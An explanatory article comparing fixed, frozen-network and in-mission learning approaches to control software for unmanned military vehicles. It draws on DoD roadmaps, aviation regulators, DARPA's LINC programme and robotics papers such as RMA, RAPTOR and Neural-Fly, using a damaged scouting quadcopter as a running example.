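# Learning in the field versus fixed programming in unmanned military systems

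## What fixed behaviour and learning in the field mean

Unmanned systems are vehicles and weapons with no person aboard, in the air, on land or at sea. An operator may steer one by radio, or software may run it for hours without intervention. Either way, the software needs responses to unplanned events, if only because radio links fail. Engineers can fix those responses before the system enters service, or let data from its missions change them afterwards.

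The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) is a 25-year plan for military drones, ground robots and uncrewed vessels. It argues in section 5.4.2 that future systems must adapt to and learn from the environment they operate in because "every possible contingency cannot be programmed a priori" (in advance). A contingency here is a situation that arises in use and calls for a different response from the planned one.

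Adaptation in the field has to be fast enough to be useful within the adversary's decision loop, the cycle in which an opponent observes, decides and acts. Vehicles should be able to pass their lessons to others that have not yet met the situation. Even in a hostile and uncertain environment, learning must not harm safety, reliability, or the ability to work with the operator and other autonomous systems. These demands conflict, because speed leaves little time to check a lesson and sharing spreads an unchecked lesson to the whole fleet. The Department of Defense acknowledged part of the difficulty, noting that the flexibility it wanted would complicate the predictability that commanders need before they trust a machine.

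All this described a need that no existing product met. Four months earlier, Junker (2011) had told the Pentagon's science and technology leadership in *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief* that existing unmanned vehicles followed rules, handled fairly simple missions and did poorly in complex, uncertain surroundings.

The later roadmaps kept the aim but dropped the wording. The autonomy section of the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) omits the "a priori" sentence and its conditions. The underlying claim still appears in a chart of the Army's plans for ground robots, according to which "scripting all needed behaviors is not tractable" and existing robots learn shallowly and generalise badly. The Army wanted a robot to learn from interacting with the physical world, for instance from finding a door locked. Elsewhere in the same section, people are responsible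 for improvement and must keep updating the software's decision loops through manual analysis and training.

In its roadmap for fiscal years 2017 to 2042, the Department of Defense still expected machine learning to bring greater autonomy, but it changed its approach to safety. The 2011 text had required the learning itself to do no harm. For the most demanding adaptive systems, the later roadmap proposed moving much of the testing burden onto run-time assurance, in which a separate, simple and verified monitor watches a complex controller in use and overrides it before it crosses a safety limit.

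### Automatic and autonomous systems

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating "autonomous" and "learning" as one idea. The Department of Defense defined an automatic system as fully preprogrammed. It can follow a path it is given and correct for small disturbances, but it cannot work out the path from a goal. An autonomous system receives a goal from people and selects its own behaviour to reach it, under laws and strategies that developers have written and tested. The 2017-2042 edition describes automated systems as bound by prescriptive rules that allow no deviation, and autonomous systems as governed by broad rules that allow it.

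People in the trade often say "autonomy" when they mean automation, as the Department of Defense complained in the 2013 edition. The department's unmanned aircraft at the time flew under remote control and followed preprogrammed instructions when the link dropped.

The 2011 definition makes learning optional for autonomous systems, which can develop modified strategies for themselves if developers use machine learning. Junker illustrated rising levels of autonomy with a vehicle whose path is blocked. The least autonomous vehicle crashes into the obstacle. A more autonomous one notes the obstacle and takes another route. The most autonomous, when all routes are blocked, explores unknown ground and makes a new map. Even that vehicle may run the same program throughout, because a map is data that the program writes and reads. The dispute over learning is about the control logic, meaning the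 rules, equations or trained network that turn what a system senses into what it does.

For example, a small scouting quadcopter, an unarmed aircraft with four rotors, is flying home after photographing a bridge when jamming cuts off its satellite positioning and a strong crosswind sets in. A stone also chipped one of its rotors at take-off. Each of these problems has a standard response when it occurs alone. Without satellite positioning, the aircraft can hold its heading toward home for as long as the trip should take. In a crosswind, it leans into the wind and runs its motors harder. With a damaged rotor, it flies gently and avoids steep angles.

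The responses conflict when these problems occur together. Leaning into the wind takes more thrust than the chipped rotor can produce. Without a position fix, the aircraft may be unable to measure its sideways drift, and an uncorrected wind of 10 metres per second carries it 3 kilometres off course in five minutes.

### Training, freezing and testing

Write the quadcopter's control logic as u = f(x; w), where x stands for the sensor readings, u for the motor commands, and w for the numbers inside the function. In a hand-written controller w may be a dozen settings. In a neural network it is thousands or millions of weights. Training means choosing w from data. Developers run the network on recorded or simulated examples, measure its error L, and shift the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

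w(new) = w(old) − η × (slope of L at w(old))

Here η is a small step size, and developers repeat the step until the error stops falling. In use, the network only computes u from x. If w no longer changes, the model is frozen.

A frozen network and a hand-written program therefore both have fixed behaviour, meaning that their control logic does not change after release. The aircraft can still respond to changing conditions, because a stronger wind changes x and the same function then returns a different u. A frozen network can even use the last few seconds of readings to respond to a weakened rotor, provided that its training included weak rotors. Learning in the field begins when data from operations change w or f itself.

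Freezing matters because testers verify and validate a system before release. The Department of Defense defines verification and validation as the process of checking that a system meets its specifications and fulfils its intended purpose. If the specification requires the quadcopter to hold position within two metres in winds up to 10 metres per second, verification measures whether it does. Validation checks whether the scouts who need a picture of the bridge will get one. An aircraft can pass verification and fail validation if the specification never mentioned jamming. A forgotten contingency is usually a gap of this kind, where the software meets every stated requirement but a necessary one was left out. The 2011 planners conceded that no such process can guarantee error-free operation of a complex system, and asked for policy guidelines so that a vehicle would still behave appropriately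 in a situation nobody had anticipated.

Test results apply to the version that the testers flew. Once w changes, somebody has to show that the results still hold, which is why software that rewrites itself is hard to verify.

### When learning happens, and what it changes

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in 2024 by the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, separates "learned" AI, which is static once released, from "learning" AI, which adapts in its operational environment. The distinction depends on whether the designer directly controls the algorithm. Some specialists call the two off-line and on-line learning, but the FAA avoided these terms because readers might think "on-line" meant connected to the internet. The FAA plans separate assurance methods for each. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency as saying that designers can assure learned AI during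 design and validation, and that small uncrewed aircraft are ideal for gaining early experience. According to a passage reproduced in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its initial safety profile.

Two categories, fixed and learning, are too few for military use, because a vehicle's software can be updated between missions. When the vehicle returns, engineers can take the data off it, retrain the software on the ground, test the result and load a new version before the next flight. This between-mission updating is learning in the field, since operational data change the control logic, but the designer controls every release and the software does not change during flight. On-board learning takes place in the vehicle during the mission.

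How much a system changes matters as much as when it changes. A controller that corrects one number and a controller that rewrites itself are both described as "learning", although they otherwise have little in common.

| What changes | Between missions | During the mission |
|---|---|---|
| A few parameters | Engineers find the weak rotor in the flight log and enter a new thrust value | The flight software re-estimates each rotor's thrust many times a second |
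| The perception model | Engineers retrain the image network on photographs from the last flight | The image network adjusts its weights to the dust and light around it |
| The whole control logic | Engineers retrain the complete controller in simulation, using the recorded wind | The aircraft tries out new ways of flying and keeps those that score better |

The top row of the table describes a modest kind of learning, in which a few seconds of flight yield plenty of evidence about a single thrust value and a programmer can set its minimum and maximum in advance. Learning in the bottom row needs far more experience than one flight supplies, and no engineer can read a million changed weights to see what the aircraft will now do. Anyone who says that military vehicles should or should not learn has to specify which cell of the table they mean.

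### Why nobody can finish the list

Computer scientists had met the roadmap's problem decades earlier. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had proposed a program that would decide what to do by logical deduction from facts about the world. He soon found that he could not list all the conditions an ordinary action needs to succeed. In *Circumscription* (1980), he called this the qualification problem and gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions makes a rule for using the boat almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another condition.

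He then imagined giving an "inventive dunce" an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-seat boat. The dunce suggests walking to a bridge upstream. Told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. Shown the correct solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Each time the puzzle is reworded to rule out one exception, he can raise another.

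Even a finite list would be unmanageable. Suppose that engineers describe the quadcopter's flight by 20 conditions, such as wind speed, battery charge, light, rotor wear and satellite signal, and allow each only 5 values. That gives 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, combinations. A simulator that ran one case per millisecond would need about 3,000 years to run them all. A thousand simulators would cut that to three years, but each extra condition multiplies the total by five, so adding five conditions would push the time back above 3,000 years.

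That figure may overstate the difficulty. Programmers do not write a separate response for each case, since a single feedback rule handles every wind that the motors can overcome. Testers do not need to try every combination either, if most faults arise from a few conditions acting together. Taking the 20 conditions three at a time, with all their values, gives 142,500 combinations, and the same simulator could run each one separately in under three minutes total. The quadcopter's problem arises from one such combination of three. So a large number of cases does not by itself show that fixed software must fail.

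Any such count covers only conditions somebody thought of, which is the more serious objection to it. If nobody listed a chipped rotor, the simulator can run for 3,000 years without simulating one. The Department of Defense gave the example of volcanic ash, whose course nobody can reliably predict when an eruption begins. Adding probabilities to the list does not solve the problem because, as McCarthy pointed out, people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have framed the unusual possibilities, let alone estimated how likely they are.

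But his remedy was not learning. He proposed a rule of conjecture, circumscription, which lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those the known facts force it to accept. In his notation, with an arrow for "implies":

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

Here P means "prevents the crossing", A is the known facts about P, and Φ is any narrower candidate list of obstacles. If Φ also satisfies the facts, and everything on it is an obstacle, then there are no obstacles beyond Φ. Unlike a deduction in ordinary logic, this conclusion can be overturned by a new fact. If the program is told that the boat leaks, it no longer concludes that the boat is enough to make the crossing.

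A programmer can write that kind of caution once. The quadcopter can assume that it is able to fly home, but land as soon as its tilt or vibration passes a limit, whatever the cause. This rule covers stones, ice and birds without listing them. However, landing ends the mission, and over a river it means losing the aircraft. Being unable to list every hazard therefore makes learning necessary only where such a general fallback does not exist or its losses are unacceptable. Learning has a qualification problem too, because a thrust correction that saved the aircraft with a chipped rotor becomes wrong when a technician fits a new one.

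### The four positions

Supporters of fixing behaviour before use want the quadcopter to run exactly the software that its testers approved, with fallbacks for situations they did not foresee. Supporters of learning during the mission want it to adjust to the chipped rotor and the wind while it can still get home. Supporters of learning between missions would accept the risk to this one aircraft, give the recorded data to engineers, and send out the next aircraft with a tested new version of the software. Supporters of learning within fixed safety limits would let the quadcopter adapt in flight, with a simple, non-learning monitor that takes over before the aircraft exceeds its permitted speed or tilt, or leaves its permitted area.

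## The case for fixing behaviour before use

Engineers who want to fix behaviour before release rely on rules that respond to the effects of an event, whatever its cause, and on networks that learn to adapt during training and are then frozen. Critics of fixed behaviour often imagine a program that looks up each situation in a table and has no response when the entry is missing, but few flight controllers work that way.

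### Handling a case that nobody named

Feedback control is the oldest of these methods. The flight computer measures the gap between where the aircraft is and where it should be, then issues a command that shrinks the gap. For a quadcopter following a straight line home, a standard rule is:

sideways force = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the sideways distance from the line, and engineers choose the three K settings before release. The Kp term pushes the aircraft back toward the line and the Kd term damps its swing. With those two alone, a steady wind would hold the aircraft off course. If the wind pushes with 2 newtons and Kp supplies 4 newtons per metre of error, the aircraft settles half a metre from the line, where the forces balance. The Ki term removes this error because it keeps growing until the aircraft is back on the line. The rule uses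 no measurement of wind, and the same settings would correct for an off-centre battery or a bent arm.

A similar rule keeps the quadcopter level despite its chipped rotor, using gyroscopes, which jamming cannot affect. Staying on the line is harder because the aircraft has no reliable value for e without satellite positioning. Feedback corrects only the errors that the aircraft can measure, and only as far as the motors' spare power allows.

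Robust control deals with a machine that differs from its designers' model. Suppose that the flight computer measures a tilt error and commands a correction of g times that error, but the rotors deliver only a fraction k of what they should. The error that remains is:

new error = (1 − k × g) × old error

A designer who knew that k was exactly 1 would set g to 1 and remove the whole error in one correction. If the designer knows only that k lies between 0.5 and 1, the best choice is g = 4/3, which leaves at most a third of the error each time and less than half a per cent after five corrections. This guarantee holds whether the rotor is chipped, the rotor is iced or a bearing is worn, but it makes corrections less precise when the rotor is undamaged. It also fails outside the assumed range. With a rotor 60 per cent stronger than expected, every correction makes the error larger.

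Aircraft respond differently to slow and fast disturbances, so engineers check a stability condition at every frequency. A controller that is stable on the model stays stable on the real aircraft as long as |T| × |Δ| < 1 at each frequency, where T is the response of the controlled aircraft and Δ is the largest proportional error the designers allow for in their model.

When a better correction won't solve the problem, replanning software can look for a new route. It holds a map, a goal and a method for finding the best path, and it repeats the search whenever the inputs change. If the quadcopter can fly at 12 metres per second through the air in a crosswind of 10, it can point partly into the wind and make √(12² − 10²), or about 6.6, metres per second along its line. It then covers the last 3 kilometres in seven and a half minutes. If the weak rotor limits it to 8 metres per second, it cannot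 hold that line. Every place it can still reach lies within about 53 degrees of straight downwind, and a planner given the new speed can search that area for somewhere to land. Programmers don't have to write a specific rule for chipped rotors in crosswinds. But the planner requires the aircraft's position and the wind as inputs, so in this case it needs a substitute for satellite navigation, such as a downward-facing camera that measures drift over the ground.

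When no plan works, the software falls back on a simple action that its designers chose in advance. Each of the usual ones suits the quadcopter differently:

- Returning home is what it was already doing, and without a position fix it may miss by kilometres.
- Loitering makes sense if the jamming will soon stop, but an aircraft that cannot measure its drift will move with the wind while it waits.
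- Asking a person works if the radio link has survived, since an operator might recognise the river in the camera picture and steer by it.
- Aborting means landing at once, which protects people on the ground but may hand the aircraft and its photographs to whoever finds it.

Designers can arrange an aircraft's fallback actions in a fixed sequence. For example, the aircraft tries to reach an operator for ten seconds, loiters for a minute if its tilt is steady, and lands if the battery or tilt passes a limit. A commander can change the sequence before take-off, for instance by ruling out a landing on the enemy's side of a river. The control logic stays as the testers approved it, provided that they tested each permitted sequence.

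### How a frozen network adapts

The robust controller above has to compromise because it never estimates k. Neural networks have the same problem when developers train them with domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws a new mass, friction or motor strength for each training run. A network whose only input is the current sensor readings must act in a way that suits every machine it might be flying, so it learns to fly them all as gently as the weakest one needs.

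Memory offers a way out. If the network also receives the recent past, it can compare what it commanded with what happened:

u(t) = f(recent sensor readings, recent commands; w)

A heavily loaded machine responds sluggishly, and a trained network can recognise that and push harder. The weights w stay the same throughout.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) showed how well fixing behaviour before use can work on a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. The method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, trains in two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the simulator gives the walking network 17 values describing its surroundings and body that no real robot could measure directly, including its load, the strength of each of its 12 motors and the friction of the ground. A small encoder network compresses these into eight numbers, z, and the walking network learns by trial and error to choose joint positions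 that suit them. This took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about a day on a desktop computer.

The second phase removes the privileged facts. A separate adaptation network receives only the last half-second of joint movements and commands, and learns to estimate the eight numbers by minimising ‖ẑ − z‖², the squared distance between its estimate and the true values. Kumar and colleagues trained it on data from the robot walking with the network's own estimates, which were poor at first, because training only on examples of good walking would have left it unprepared for a stumble. On the real robot, both networks run with fixed weights. The adaptation network updates its estimate ten times a second, and the walking network issues commands a hundred times a second.

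In simulation, the full system completed 73.5 per cent of its runs, compared with 52.1 per cent with adaptation switched off and 62.4 per cent for a network trained by domain randomisation alone. An "expert" given the true conditions completed only 76.2 per cent, so half a second of history provided most of the useful information about those conditions. A competing method that tuned its estimate on 40,000 samples gathered in the test conditions finished last, at 41.7 per cent. Supporters of fixed behaviour can fairly cite that result, though the test favoured fast methods because it changed the conditions about once every hundred steps.

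The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of attempts. In one recorded crossing, two of the eight numbers shifted when its feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the ground remained slippery. The robot also carried 12 kilograms, although it had trained with loads of only up to 6. The indoor comparisons rest on about five trials each, so 80 per cent means four successes, and one different result would change the score by about 20 percentage points.

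Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) apply the idea to quadcopters in *RAPTOR*. They built what they call a foundation policy, a controller trained on such varied examples that most machines it later flies will resemble one from its training. They generated 1,000 simulated quadcopters with different weights, sizes and motors, trained a specialist network to fly each one, and then trained a single small network to imitate all the specialists. The small network was given no information about which aircraft it was flying and had to infer this from the aircraft's responses, using a memory of 16 numbers that it updates in flight.

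The finished network has 2,084 weights, few enough to run on the chip in a toy-sized drone. Without retraining, it flew ten real quadcopters weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. It handled outdoor gusts of up to 10 metres per second and recovered after someone struck an aircraft hard enough to tip it past 90 degrees. Eschmann and colleagues also replaced one, two and then three of an aircraft's two-blade propellers with three-blade ones. The network kept control and followed a set path, although its training had never included an aircraft with unequal propellers. On a standard figure-eight course, its average error on one small drone was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a network trained specifically for that drone.

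For the scouting quadcopter, this is the most relevant evidence that fixed software can handle an unlisted rotor fault. However, the test used a mismatched propeller, which may still produce plenty of thrust, so it does not show how the software would handle a chipped rotor. The method also would not solve the jamming, because the network depends heavily on velocity readings to identify the aircraft. Delays of 10 to 30 milliseconds in those readings made simulated aircraft bob up and down. Eschmann and colleagues name satellite positioning drift as a similar weakness.

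The line between adapting and learning is blurred. Eschmann and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could estimate the aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's memory, explaining about 95 per cent of the variation. The frozen network is therefore estimating much the same quantity as software that recalculates its thrust settings in flight, and that software counts as on-board learning. But the frozen network keeps its estimate in a temporary memory, which an engineer can clear to restore exactly the controller that the testers flew. The quadcopter system in *Learning on the Fly* (2025) instead retrains its control network every five seconds on the last few seconds of flight, so the aircraft no longer uses the weights that were tested.

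### One version, many aircraft

Adaptation with frozen weights also keeps the main operational advantage of fixed behaviour, which is that test results apply to an identifiable version of the software. If version 4.2 of the quadcopter's software passed 5,000 simulated flights and 60 real ones, those results apply to every aircraft carrying it. If one crashes, investigators can run its recorded sensor readings through the same software on the ground, starting from the same memory, and get the same commands. They can then check whether the rest of the fleet would have done the same.

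Suppose instead that 200 quadcopters each learn separately for a week. The unit now has 200 slightly different controllers, and investigators studying a crash learn about only one of them. A sergeant who has watched one aircraft handle a crosswind can no longer assume that the next will handle it the same way. The FAA stresses this kind of familiarity. Drawing on long experience with automated cockpits, it says that pilots need a solid understanding of how their automation works and how it malfunctions.

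A frozen network is less predictable than it sounds if it has a memory. Two quadcopters with identical software may respond differently to the same gust if one has just been carrying a heavier camera. A commander can predict the range of responses that testers observed, but not the exact response. Freezing a network also doesn't make it easier to interpret. As the FAA points out, engineers can trace a line of ordinary flight software back to the requirement it serves, but they can't do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. Freezing gives testers a stable system to work with, but they still have to test it to find out what it does.

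When every aircraft runs the same fixed software, an opponent who discovers a trick that fools one can use it against all of them. Supporters of fixed behaviour answer that engineers can likewise find a fault once and correct it in every aircraft.

### What civil regulators allow after release

Civil aviation authorities are having to turn the argument for fixing behaviour before use into rules, and the FAA has chosen to start with frozen models, which do not learn in service. Civil rules do not bind military aircraft, which the armed forces approve themselves, but they show what experienced safety engineers are willing to sign off on.

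Under the FAA's roadmap, a manufacturer may record data from aircraft in service, train the model further and release an updated version, if each version goes through safety assurance. The time assurance takes limits how often the software can change. Once an aircraft is in service, the manufacturer monitors the model through the same safety programme that covers the rest of the aircraft, and has to respond if operating conditions move outside the range considered at approval.

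If a model keeps learning in service, nobody can qualify each new version before it flies, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA suggests this might require new regulations or repeated certification, but in July 2024 it gave the work lower priority and expected it to stay at the earliest stage of research for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for frozen models in highly safety-critical roles might be possible in three to five years.

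The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along in writing rules. It published a formal proposal in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says the proposal covers systems that learn from labelled examples and systems that find patterns without labels. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

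In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists configuration control, which means recording exactly which version is installed, among its assurance requirements. It also suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect falling performance after release, or a drift in the data away from what the model was trained on. These measures suit a model that changes only when someone installs a new version, although the paper does not expressly rule out learning in service.

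EASA (2026) opened the newest draft of its technical guidance for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and "Level 3" systems, which may operate with no person present, but neither addition permits learning in flight. Reinforcement learning can be finished before use, as when Kumar and colleagues did it entirely in simulation and froze the result. EASA's levels measure how much a person is involved, so a Level 3 aircraft can run completely fixed software.

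Manufacturers also need an agreed way to show compliance. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation electronics in Europe, formed a joint committee to write a standard for this, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August, and slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. The FAA lists the document as a standard for "learned", or frozen, AI. On that description, a manufacturer could use it to support a frozen model and later a retrained replacement, but not a model that keeps learning between approvals. Even reinforcement learning is left to a separate study of the standard's gaps, which EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists for June 2027.

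The FAA's decision to postpone the question is good evidence that nobody yet has an accepted method for assuring a system that changes itself. It is weaker evidence that such systems are dangerous, because the FAA did not report any failures. Civil regulators also weigh different risks. An airliner that diverts to another airport inconveniences its passengers, whereas a military aircraft that turns back may leave soldiers without information they need.

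### Where fixed behaviour falls short

A frozen network can adapt only to the kinds of change its training prepared it for. In simulation, Eschmann and colleagues tested their controller on a quadcopter with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, although training had covered ratios only up to 5. The quadcopter stayed in the air but held its height badly, and it flew well again once they capped the thrust at the trained limit. The walking robot had no camera and could not detect rocks in advance from its joints. It sometimes failed when rocks blocked several legs at once or when it dropped suddenly on stairs.

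Still, some of the successes lay outside the training range, such as the doubled load and the mismatched propellers, so the training range does not sharply limit what the aircraft can handle. This helps the pilot more than the tester, because the aircraft may well survive conditions that nobody simulated, but no one can say beforehand which ones it will survive.

A more basic limit is that nothing carries over to the next flight. Eschmann and colleagues clear their network's memory each time it takes control. If an enemy introduces a new kind of jamming on Monday, an aircraft that meets it on Friday is no better prepared than the first one was. Fixed behaviour copes best with variation within familiar bounds and worst with an opponent who studies it.

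An enemy can also exploit fallbacks. Landing or turning back may save the aircraft but give the enemy what he wanted, and an enemy who notices that jamming sends drones home will jam more often. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft flies 100 missions, ten of which end in a fallback, and learning would have rescued five of those ten. If a completed mission is worth one aircraft, learning gains the equivalent of five aircraft. But if a bad lesson spread through the fleet and destroyed it, all 100 aircraft would be lost, so learning is worthwhile only if the chance of this happening over those missions is below 5 per cent. If jamming raises the number of fallbacks to 40 and learning would rescue half of them, the acceptable chance rises to 20 per cent.

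These figures are invented, and they leave out injuries to people, which no number of aircraft can offset. But they show why supporters of fixed behaviour can accept that it fails and still prefer it. A commander can plan for the limited loss of a failed mission, perhaps by sending two quadcopters to the bridge, whereas a bad lesson may go unnoticed until many aircraft have acted on it.

Advocates of fixed behaviour would add that people often credit learning with solving problems it cannot, such as a jammed signal or lost thrust from a damaged rotor. A camera that navigates by landmarks would help the quadcopter more than any change to its network's weights, and engineers can test the camera before it flies. If the training is at fault, they can widen the simulated conditions and release a new version. This takes little computing for a network as small as RAPTOR's, whose whole training took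 about 36 hours on one laptop.

Supporters of fixed behaviour concede something when they propose adding new conditions in later releases. Engineers must find out which conditions to add, and in a war much of that information will come from aircraft that met them. Once engineers use mission data to shape the next release, they are updating the system between missions. A strict supporter of fixed behaviour must either anticipate the enemy's next move in a simulator or accept that the software will grow steadily more out of date.

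## The case for learning during the mission

Supporters of on-board learning begin with cases where a vehicle's software proves wrong during a mission. Radio barely penetrates seawater, a jammer can cut off an aircraft, and a damaged machine may have seconds before it falls or tips over. If a quadcopter chips a rotor in flight, engineers might have an excellent fix by the next day, but the quadcopter has to get home before then.

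Balasuriya, Mayer and Fry (2023), in *Challenges and Progress in Behavior-Based Adaptive Autonomy*, give several reasons why operators may be unable to adjust a vehicle in real time. The vehicle's surroundings may block communication, or an adversary may interfere with it. Operators may also choose not to use a working link, because a transmission can reveal a hidden vehicle. In ecologically sensitive areas, regulations may restrict transmissions.

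The argument for learning during the mission rests on changes that the designers did not plan for. Isolation alone does not call for learning. Defiant, an experimental ship from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), can stay at sea for up to 90 days with nobody aboard. According to MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant*, the company Arc is building it a power system that monitors itself and resolves faults without human help. Engineers can design that ability in before the ship sails.

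### What DARPA asked for

DARPA set out the military case when it launched its Learning Introspective Control (LINC) research programme in August 2021. "Introspective" means that the vehicle monitors its own behaviour. The programme's manager, John-Francis Mergen, said that people keep modifying military equipment and that each modification changes its safe operating limits (DARPA, 2021). GPS Daily's *Enabling Military Systems to Adapt to the Unexpected* (2021) gives the example of the Humvee, a military truck designed to last 15 years. Modernisation will push the fleet's average age past 37 years.

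DARPA's call for proposals, *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), covers damage as well as modification. For example, a radar dish added to a truck makes it top-heavy and catches the wind, and a bird strike changes how a drone flies. Buying a modification through official channels can take months or years, and the operator has to cope in the meantime.

The drone hit by a bird is a stronger example for learning during the mission than the truck fitted with a radar dish, because the damage happens in flight, when no one has a chance to load new software. Whoever bolts the dish onto the parked truck could load new software at the same time. Slow procurement is the obstacle there, and a faster way of issuing updates would remove it.

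DARPA rejected "exhaustive pretraining for the changed environment" because nobody can train a system for changes they have not anticipated. The objection applies directly to frozen networks that adapt through memory. But DARPA was willing to use pre-trained networks as a starting point, so the disagreement is about whether training can be completed before the vehicle leaves.

DARPA planned LINC as a 48-month programme in three phases, with up to $24 million for the teams working on control. The first phase used the GVR-BOT, a tracked Army robot that weighs about 11 kilograms without its batteries. To imitate damage and modification, government testers could weaken a motor, switch off sensors, or drain a water tank on the robot's back by remote control. Teams were not supposed to use cameras to judge what the load was doing, and they would not learn the course's dimensions before the test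 that ended each phase. These rules made it harder to prepare a response in advance.

In the first phase, DARPA let the robot send its calculations over Wi-Fi to a 24-core computer, which a jammed vehicle could not do. It did not expect teams to manage with a phone and the vehicle's own processors until the second phase.

### The update loop

A LINC vehicle continually compares its behaviour with a model of itself, decides whether any difference threatens its stability, and changes its control law if so. For the quadcopter with the chipped rotor, the loop would run as follows:

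1. **Predict.** The flight computer wants 4 newtons of thrust from the front-left rotor. It sends the command that would produce 4 newtons from a healthy rotor and calculates how the aircraft should move.
2. **Measure.** The gyroscopes show the aircraft tipping toward that corner. From its weight and the length of its arms, the computer works out that the rotor produced only 3.4 newtons, a loss of 15 per cent.
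3. **Re-estimate.** The computer moves its estimate of the loss halfway toward the measurement.
4. **Act.** It raises the next command to make up for the loss it now believes in, and starts again.

The third step is a single line of arithmetic:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (measured loss − old estimate)

| Updates so far | Estimated loss | Thrust commanded | Thrust delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
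| 0 | 0% | 4.00 N | 3.40 N |
| 1 | 7.5% | 4.32 N | 3.68 N |
| 2 | 11.25% | 4.51 N | 3.83 N |
| 3 | 13.1% | 4.60 N | 3.91 N |

After five updates, the estimate is within half a percentage point of the true value. At 50 updates per second, that takes a tenth of a second.

The computer could close the whole gap at once if its measurements were perfect, but a gust can tip the aircraft just as a weak rotor does. Designers therefore have to choose between learning quickly and ignoring noise. If the estimate is correct at 15 per cent and a gust produces a reading of 35 per cent, a full step moves the estimate to 35, a half step to 25, and a step of one tenth to only 17. However, the one-tenth step would need 33 updates to find the original fault, compared with five for the half step.

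Ordinary feedback would also push the tipping aircraft back toward level without estimating anything, but the advantage of an estimate is that other software can use it. If a healthy rotor can produce at most 5 newtons, the chipped one can produce only 4.25, and the route planner needs that figure to calculate how fast the aircraft can fly and where it can still land. DARPA wanted LINC vehicles to recalculate their operating limits this way after every change.

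The loop assumes the fault is in the rotor. If a gyroscope has failed instead, the computer will adjust a healthy rotor and may tip the aircraft over. DARPA warned that an older form of adaptive control could damage a system in this way because it did not distinguish sensor faults from other faults. The agency asked teams to compare evidence from several sensors before changing anything. On the quadcopter, an accelerometer that recorded no unexpected movement would be evidence that the gyroscope had failed.

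### Retraining part of a network

The thrust estimate is the shallowest kind of learning, since it changes one number whose meaning an engineer understands. Wind is harder to reduce to one number because its force depends on the aircraft's speed, its tilt and the airflow from its own rotors. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, dealt with this by training most of a network before flight and leaving its last layer adjustable:

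unknown force = φ(x) × a

Here x is the aircraft's current motion and motor commands, and φ is a set of features that the network calculates from x to describe how air generally acts on this type of aircraft. The short list of coefficients a combines those features to describe the current wind, and only these coefficients are adjusted in flight.

To train φ, O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6-kilogram quadcopter for two minutes in each of six steady winds, up to 6.1 metres per second. A second network predicted the wind from the features, and the training penalised features that made the wind identifiable, which forced everything specific to one wind into the coefficients. Training took five minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

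A computer the size of a credit card adjusted the coefficients in flight, using both the difference between the predicted and measured force and the aircraft's distance from its intended path. O'Connell and colleagues compared several controllers on a figure-eight course in a wind tunnel. The table gives each controller's average distance from the path in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 12.1 m/s | Wind varying around 8.5 m/s |
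|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with slow error correction | 10.8 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| Fast force estimate, no learned features | 5.0 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features learned on another drone | 3.4 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly stayed accurate in a wind twice as strong as any in its training, which is good evidence for a fixed set of features with adjustable coefficients. But in the strongest wind, most of the improvement came from estimating the force quickly, which cut the error by 10.4 centimetres. The learned features removed another 2.5. A designer who wants steadier flight might reasonably use only the fast force estimate, which is simpler and leaves much less to test.

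The wind-tunnel aircraft also got its position from infrared cameras accurate to about a centimetre. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and a light breeze, its average error was 7.5 centimetres. The scouting quadcopter has neither the cameras nor satellite positioning, so it could adjust its coefficients only from the force error.

*MAGIC-VFM* (Lupu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applied the same design to ground vehicles under LINC and added a camera. A large pre-trained image network turns pictures of the ground into numbers, a smaller network turns those numbers into features that describe how the vehicle will slip, and the vehicle adjusts four coefficients as it drives. The image network can recognise loose gravel as soon as the vehicle reaches it, whereas a vehicle without a camera has to slip before it can detect the gravel.

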